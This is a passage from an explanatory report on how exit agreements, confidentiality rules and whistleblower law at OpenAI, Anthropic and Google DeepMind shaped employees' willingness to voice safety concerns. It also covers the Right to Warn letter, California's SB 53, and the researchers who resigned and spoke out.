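OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the company's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the article appeared. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI" and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have" (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

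The documents Vox obtained make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a termination letter that contained the 60-day condition in a single plain sentence. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity, which included the powers to cancel units and to exclude people from sales. His signature shows that he formally approved these powers a year before he said he was unaware of them, though it doesn't prove that he had read those passages, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

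Piper reported no case in which OpenAI had cancelled vested equity. But most of the former employees in her reporting had given in to the threat, so OpenAI would rarely have needed to carry it out.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release from these clauses covered a majority of past employees.

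The release excluded anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that this group included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI executives who lead Anthropic. These were some of the people best placed to describe how OpenAI's leaders behaved. She knew of no one else who had signed after 2019 and not been released.

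OpenAI reversed a five-year-old policy within six days of the first article. Many current employees had not known about the terms, and the news caused an uproar inside the company. Once the news was public, each employee knew that the others had read it too. They also had a personal interest in the matter, because the terms threatened everyone's equity. An employee could object to the terms without questioning how OpenAI developed AI, so the episode is only weak evidence that staff could win a dispute about safety in the same way.

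### How much silence the clause caused

Less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' equity, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which called for better protection for whistleblowers. But not many of the hundreds of people who had left OpenAI spoke out, which suggests that fear of losing equity was not the main thing keeping them quiet.

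Some former employees may not have trusted OpenAI's release from the agreements. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, had signed his to keep the right to sell his equity. OpenAI later told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he told TIME that by giving an interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

Others had never felt very constrained by the clause. Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. She wrote under the LessWrong post that she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle, because they cover anything a person has seen inside the company.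 She also mentioned that labs can use informal power against critics, for example by being less willing to collaborate with them or by making life harder for their colleagues, and that researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought some people had felt quite constrained while others might not even have noticed the clause. He also suggested that most people don't want to disparage a former employer or get involved in a controversy. Barnes and Hilton were both willing to comment in public, so they may have been less afraid than those who stayed quiet. Even so, their accounts make it unlikely that the clause was the only important cause of the silence.

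### The complaint to the securities regulator

In the summer of 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. SEC rules forbid companies to stop anyone reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency. The whistleblowers' lawyers followed up with a letter dated 1 July, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made public.

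Luskin (2024) summarised the allegations for a whistleblowing site in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. She worked for the law firm that brought the complaint, so the article gives one side's account. The lawyers argued that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up legal rewards for whistleblowing. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI even if it had already corrected its contracts, noting that the regulator had penalised the engineering company KBR in 2015 although KBR had agreed to change its wording.

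Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's policies appeared to "cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often OpenAI had agreed.

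WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but that it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. No fine or settlement appears to have become public. Even a ruling against OpenAI would mainly have protected people who report to the authorities, and would have done little for an employee who wanted to tell a journalist or her colleagues that the company was being reckless.

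### Other labs, and the terms in 2026

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In mid-2024 an outside critic, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. He did not know of Anthropic threatening to take away vested equity, as OpenAI had. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never made vested equity depend on such a promise, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic was removing those terms, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

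There is much less evidence about Google. One former OpenAI employee replied to the LessWrong post that he had an agreement with Google's parent company, Alphabet. He described it as a "way more normal" non-solicitation clause with a time limit. One person's contract is weak evidence of what other Google staff have signed.

OpenAI's promises of May 2024 are still the clearest public guide to its exit terms, although its equity has changed. The company converted its profit units into standard equity in October 2025 and moved to ordinary restricted stock units in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). OpenAI told Vox in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But at the time it had not promised that people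 could still sell if they refused to sign or criticised the company.

Exclusion from a tender offer would now cost far more. About 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in the October 2025 offer, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, citing The Wall Street Journal. That average is more than five times what Kokotajlo expected to lose. A stock market listing would weaken this pressure, because staff could eventually sell their shares without the company's help.

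Some people with unsold shares now openly criticise OpenAI or its value. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho wrote that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could. He told Fortune (2026) that he could not sell his own shares, worth about $700,000, until some time after OpenAI went public. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed him and two colleagues. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but they believed it was punishing them for their safety advocacy.

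## The Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in May 2024 but kept its confidentiality agreements. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements across the industry. They wrote that AI could bring unprecedented benefits but also poses risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction.

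*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, no duty to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

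### The four requests

The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned. Second, it would set up a verifiably anonymous process for employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would let staff raise concerns about risks openly, even with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

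The last request posed the greatest risk to companies, and the signatories attached a concession to it. Employees should remain free to go public until their company had an adequate anonymous process, but after that they should try the process first. They should never release confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore reduce leaks by building a channel that employees trusted. The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If each employee decides, one person's poor judgement could expose details that help a rival or an attacker. If the company decides, the promise gives employees little protection.

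### Who signed

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. No current OpenAI employee did so, although more than 700 had signed the letter defending Sam Altman seven months earlier. Nobody then working at Anthropic or Meta signed at all. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter from outside the labs.

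Four of the five current employees who signed the letter withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former ones. This is what one would expect if people stay silent mainly because they fear for their jobs, though 13 people are too few to prove much. If six of the 13 signers were picked at random, at least four would be current employees about 9% of the time.

Anonymous signatures also do less than named ones to encourage others. Employees at OpenAI learned that at least four of their colleagues were worried enough to sign, but not who they were, so anyone with similar doubts could not seek them out to talk privately. In Granovetter's terms, the letter might have persuaded someone who needed three or four others to act first, but not someone who needed thirty.

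### The complaint about missing details

Critics, including the technology newsletter Platformer and Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, objected that the letter named few concrete dangers. The letter did list only broad categories of risk and described no incidents at either company, so readers could not tell whether the signatories had seen something alarming at work or simply shared worries that many outsiders had.

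The contracts that the letter criticized could explain its lack of detail, because a former employee who described an unpublished test result would have risked a lawsuit. The signatories would have had to write much the same letter whether or not they had damning secrets, so the letter doesn't show that there was anything to reveal.

The objection matters less for the letter's requests than for its effect on other staff. A company can set up an anonymous channel before anyone knows what employees will report through it. But an employee who was unsure whether her own worry was serious found nothing in the letter to help her decide.

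### Dangerous but legal

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. California's general whistleblower law, for example, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, or employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

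Suppose a researcher named Leila tests a new model at a frontier lab in San Francisco. She concludes that it would give an amateur expert-level help in making a virus that could kill thousands of people. Her managers think she is exaggerating, and no law forbids the release. If she writes to the state's Attorney General and the company fires her for it, California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect her, because she has not reported a violation. New York's law would protect her better, because it covers significant harm to even one person.

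### California's SB 53

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered companies from public information, and only OpenAI as also exceeding the revenue threshold. Other labs have probably passed both thresholds since.

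Leila can now report a danger even though the release is lawful, but only because of her job. The right belongs to "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a stolen model and injuries after a developer loses control of one. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but a product engineer who reads Leila's results and agrees with her may not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

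The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Leila's virus meets this definition. If she feared instead that a chatbot would drive hundreds of vulnerable users to suicide one at a time, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident. If she feared that criminals would direct the model to attack hospitals, the case would fall outside the definition because humans were directing the model, however many people died.

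San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill were broader, covering any employee or contractor, and that the bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

Employees in any job may report a violation of SB 53 itself. This is useful because large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If Leila's company had promised in its framework to run a certain test and then skipped it, the product engineer could report that too. But employees have less to report if their company's framework promises less.

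### Where a report goes and what happens next

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a concern about danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority to act on it. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee monthly, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses doesn't receive that report.

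Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If six people tested a model for biological risks, few people could have written an anonymous report about those tests. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies can probably work out who made a report and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to keep a reporter's identity confidential.

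An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the text published by FindLaw, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

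The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Damages in a lawsuit could be much higher, but the employee has to bring the suit herself.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how difficult such a suit could be. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. SB 53's favourable rules on proof would apply only if her objections concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and a threat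 to child safety is not obviously a catastrophic risk. Other employees, who know no more than the public, may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

SB 53 also does little about the other main reason employees give for staying silent, which is that speaking up seems futile. Even if Leila keeps her job and her report to the Attorney General convinces everyone who reads it, the company may still release the model. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

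### The federal bill

US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal the technology, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to any member of Congress, as well as to regulators, law enforcement or their own managers.

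Leila would not need to show that 50 people might die. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and doesn't define an appropriate response. If Leila's company had added a filter that she thought useless, its lawyers could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the bill therefore did not protect her. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill and work with organisations that campaign for stronger protection, want Congress to delete the phrase.

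An employee who won her case could get her job back, with damages and double the pay she had lost. At a frontier lab, the size of the award would depend heavily on whether "pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median annual pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double pay for a lost year would be about $480,000 to $620,000. That is roughly the engineer's total pay for the year, but it would not compensate her for any rise in the value of shares she never received. Courts have disagreed on how to treat unvested equity, so she could not know in advance which calculation would apply.

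The bill also would not protect a whistleblower's right to stay in the country. Many employees of frontier labs hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If they lose their jobs, they and their families may have to leave the United States long before a court hears the case, and a later award of back pay would not undo that.

Under the bill, a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee who had made a protected report. But companies could still write broad agreements, and an employee who doesn't know that hers is unenforceable will probably obey it, as many people did with OpenAI's exit terms. SB 53 goes further by barring contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It also requires companies to either keep a notice of these rights on display or send one to each covered employee every year.

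Congress has been slow to act. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

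Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress after the midterms, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes. The bill may survive the change because it has sponsors in both parties.

### The European Union

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. It also protects some people who go public, mainly those who reported to the authorities and saw no adequate action, and those with good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers anything comparable.

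The directive still requires a breach, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. If Leila worked in Dublin, she could not rely on her opinion that a lawful release was reckless. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most capable models, so she could argue that releasing this one without better safeguards broke that duty. A broad legal duty to manage risk lets employees report many disagreements about safety as possible violations. Courts in EU countries enforce the directive, so it would probably do little for her if she lost a job in San Francisco.

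The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, accepts anonymous reports through its online channel. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the channel, call it the first whistleblowing channel in the world to specialise in AI.

### The companies' own channels

OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by agreeing that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial and noting that staff already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The promise about non-disparagement clauses met part of the letter's first request, though a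 company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time.

Outsiders still know little about how these channels work in practice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps AI employees raise concerns, was still campaigning in July 2026 for companies to publish their policies. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's includes the number of people who have used it. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to issue anonymised totals of reports from covered employees, but these will not include complaints that stay inside a company.

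The explanation for public silence most favourable to the companies is that staff object privately and get results. Figures on internal reports would help to test this. If a lab received 40 reports in a year and changed its plans after 15 of them, the explanation would look plausible. If it received none, outsiders still wouldn't know whether employees had no concerns or didn't trust the channel.

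### Disagreement about goals

All these rules suit an employee who has found something wrong, such as a skipped test, a false statement or a dangerous ability. But many doubts at frontier labs are about the company's purpose. An employee may think that it is moving too fast, that it should not sell to the military, or that nobody should build AI smarter than people until someone knows how to control it. The company may be pursuing its aim openly and legally, and may already have published everything the employee would want to reveal.

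Suppose Leila's colleague Tom holds the last of these views. He could argue that the company's whole research programme is a catastrophic risk, since California's definition includes the development of models that might escape human control. But SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", and a forecast about systems that don't exist yet probably wouldn't be specific enough. Even if a court accepted his argument, he would gain only the right to send his objection to an official who can't change the company's plans.

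An employee with a concern might do better to talk to other researchers. But SB 53 protects what employees tell people who have authority over them or authority to investigate the problem, and most fellow researchers have neither. The anonymous reporting channel does not help employees find allies, because reports go to the company's officers and directors. If thirty employees reported the same objection, the directors would know how many people shared it, but each employee might still think no one else did.

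## Researchers who criticised their companies after leaving

Whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee who disagrees with her company's goals, but she can resign and then say what she thinks. Between May 2023 and February 2026, several prominent researchers left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Some accused their former employer of acting badly. Others praised it and said they wanted more freedom to talk.

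### Leaving without an accusation

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, resigned as a vice president and engineering fellow at Google in May 2023. DW reported that he denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. He did not describe a complaint that Google could have resolved by listening to him.

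Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. As senior adviser for AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness, he advised executives and the board on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had already told them a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do.

Brundage left OpenAI partly because its limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits reasonable and had helped to write them. He also wanted to be less biased. He warned that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. Sam Altman and others commented on drafts of his post about leaving, and OpenAI offered to help fund his next project. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety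 expert*, points to another possible reason that Brundage did not mention: OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job as it hired more senior policy staff.

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years and announced it in January 2025. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He thought that even a lab that wants to be careful has to hurry when its rivals cut corners. No manager at OpenAI could have fixed that alone. His farewell was mild towards OpenAI, but within three months he had also signed two documents that criticised the company directly.

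When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. Six months earlier, he had helped to dismiss Altman for alleged dishonesty. OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, but reportedly not Sutskever. Outsiders could not tell how much of his message he meant.

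### Leaving with an accusation

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, after three years on the team that became Superalignment, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Marcus, who interviewed him for *Scoop*, reported that he had lost faith that the company would honour its safety commitments. That September, Saunders made more specific accusations before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous abilities. He also said that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Critics had complained that the Right to Warn letter lacked this kind of detail.

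Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had pledged 20% of its existing computing power to the problem his team was working on, but Saunders later testified that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. On the day Leike explained his departure, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

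Zoë Hitzig, an economist and research scientist, left OpenAI on 9 February 2026 because it had decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and Hitzig thought an advertising business built on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not object to advertising as such.

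OpenAI promised to keep advertisements clearly separate from the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected it to keep that promise at first but break it later, because the advertising business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She proposed using revenue from business customers to subsidise everyone else, and giving independent bodies real power over how people's data is used. Whistleblower laws would have been little use to her, since she was predicting that a lawful product would get worse.

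Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, finished work on the same day as Hitzig. In his resignation letter, he praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity but also wrote that "the world is in peril" and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example of these pressures, and Gizmodo mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting".

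A footnote in Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic* partly explains the vagueness. He had written about these pressures in two internal documents, one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He wanted to publish them, but his confidentiality agreements did not allow it. So Sharma had tried to change Anthropic from inside, but outsiders cannot tell whether the documents describe serious failings or only give general advice. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns did not help him, because he needed permission to share confidential information.

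### Statements by groups of former staff

In August 2024 Saunders wrote to California politicians with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, who had risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Their letter supported SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the most capable models. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules should come from the federal government. They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*.

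The largest group statements came in April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to free its business from the control of its non-profit. Twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than 20 other people, including Hinton, in an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both had to approve the plan, to stop it. The signatories argued that the change would remove the officials' power to protect the public, which the non-profit existed to benefit.

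*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists five people who took part in both documents, so the two represent 16 former employees. OpenAI replied that its non-profit would become stronger and that its new structure would resemble those of other labs such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed it worked at Anthropic.

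| Statement | Date | Current OpenAI staff | Former OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | June 2024 | 4 (all anonymous) | 7 |
| Letter supporting SB 1047 | August 2024 | 0 | 2 |
| Brief in Musk's lawsuit | April 2025 | 0 | 12 |
| Letter against the restructuring | April 2025 | 0 | 9 |

No current OpenAI employee put their name to any of the four. The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast between current and former employees, because the brief was written as a statement by former employees and current staff could not have joined it. Public criticism is rare even among people who have left. More than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreements by May 2024, and the sixteen former employees in the table are equal to about 3% of 500.

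### Why criticism follows departure

Employees who criticise their company risk their salary and unvested equity, which people who have resigned have already given up. But Hinton was 75 and very famous, so fear for his salary probably had little to do with his silence. He said he held back because he was concerned about how his words would affect Google. Hirschman would have called this loyalty, which no longer constrained Hinton after he resigned.

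Leaving also frees researchers from needing the company's approval to publish. Brundage said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he cared about. Leaving let him and Hinton speak more openly, whereas Leike had raised his concerns inside the company and left when that didn't work. A lab might have kept Leike by giving his team more support, but to keep Hinton or Brundage it would have had to let staff speak and publish much more freely.

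Resigning can also make a warning more believable. Brundage noted that people often dismiss claims of rapid progress "as hype when they come from industry", since such claims also advertise the product. Suppose that 100 lab employees warn that AI will soon be dangerously powerful, 50 because they believe it and 50 because it makes their company sound impressive. A listener who cannot tell them apart should give each an even chance of being sincere. If ten of the believers and one of the others resign, citing the danger, then ten of the 11 who left are sincere, or 91%. Giving up a well-paid job is evidence that a person is sincere, though she can still be wrong.

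A resignation also makes news, but the amount of attention varies widely. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's drew about 1 million in two days, while Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the public mood explains much of the difference, because Americans had turned against the industry's data centres by then.

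### Why leavers do not represent the staff

Former employees who criticise a company are a poor guide to what its staff think. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have serious doubts. In one year, 30% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of the other 800. Doubters then make up 60 of the 140 leavers, or 43%, although they were only 20% of the staff. If half of those 60 speak publicly and the 80 leavers without serious doubts say nothing, all 30 former employees the public hears from will be critical.

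Public statements by former staff can understate dissent, because contracts and friendships keep some critics quiet after they leave, and a polite farewell can hide a serious dispute. Former staff may also have new interests that affect what they say. Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and Brundage planned to start a non-profit.

Former employees' testimony is more useful for finding out what happened inside a company. Leike and Saunders, who both saw OpenAI from the inside, said it neglected safety work. But they belonged to the same team and shared its view of the danger from AI. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that other leading researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered such fears overblown. An OpenAI engineer who agreed with them might have thought Leike's team was getting more than enough resources.

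### Whether departures weakened dissent at OpenAI

What happened at OpenAI in 2024 fits Hirschman's argument that departures weaken dissent within an organisation. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI, only about 16 remained by August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023. Since the company kept growing, the remaining 16 were probably less than 2% of its staff.

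Some departures also seem to have encouraged colleagues to leave instead of taking up the objection inside the company. When Leike resigned, his colleague Carroll Wainwright wrote publicly that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe, Hetzner reported. Three weeks later Wainwright signed the Right to Warn letter as a former employee. A policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI for more than three years gave Brundage's departure and the breakup of his team as reasons for leaving.

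Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what could be published. He warned that those who stayed were prone to groupthink, because the majority's opinion and their own incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable. In his parting message, Brundage also told colleagues that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*.

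OpenAI's spokesperson sent Goldman almost the same statement that the company had given The New York Times in June about the Right to Warn letter, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In its reply to Goldman, the company said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, but it did not dispute Kokotajlo's figures or respond to his claim about publication.

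Kokotajlo's figures are one critic's estimate, made four months after he left OpenAI, and he did not say how many new safety researchers the company had hired. He acknowledged that some members of the dissolved Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. Brundage also described tighter limits on publishing, but he attributed them to OpenAI's prominence and did not accuse it of suppressing research on risk. The evidence that OpenAI lost many of its most likely internal critics is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it silenced those who stayed.

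A critic's departure can matter less if they have more influence outside the company, and former staff have sometimes helped change what OpenAI did. In May 2024, OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clauses within days of Kelsey Piper's first report, which relied on accounts from former employees. In May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter to the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control of the business after all. Later that year, the business still became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

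It is hard to say how much credit the former employees deserve for that second change, because a coalition of charities, foundations and labour groups also lobbied against the plan, Musk was suing, and the attorneys general could have blocked it. In both cases, though, the critics had a specific demand and powerful allies. OpenAI's own staff were angry about the exit agreements, and the restructuring needed official approval.

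Former staff achieved less when they lacked such allies or wanted a broader change. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although Saunders and Kokotajlo had supported the bill. Leike had wanted OpenAI to put safety ahead of new products, which no regulator could order it to do. Later in May 2024, the company set up a committee to advise on safety and security, perhaps partly because of the criticism. Leike had told his former colleagues that he was counting on them to change the company's culture, but by August about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

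## What lab staff said when asked to take a public stance

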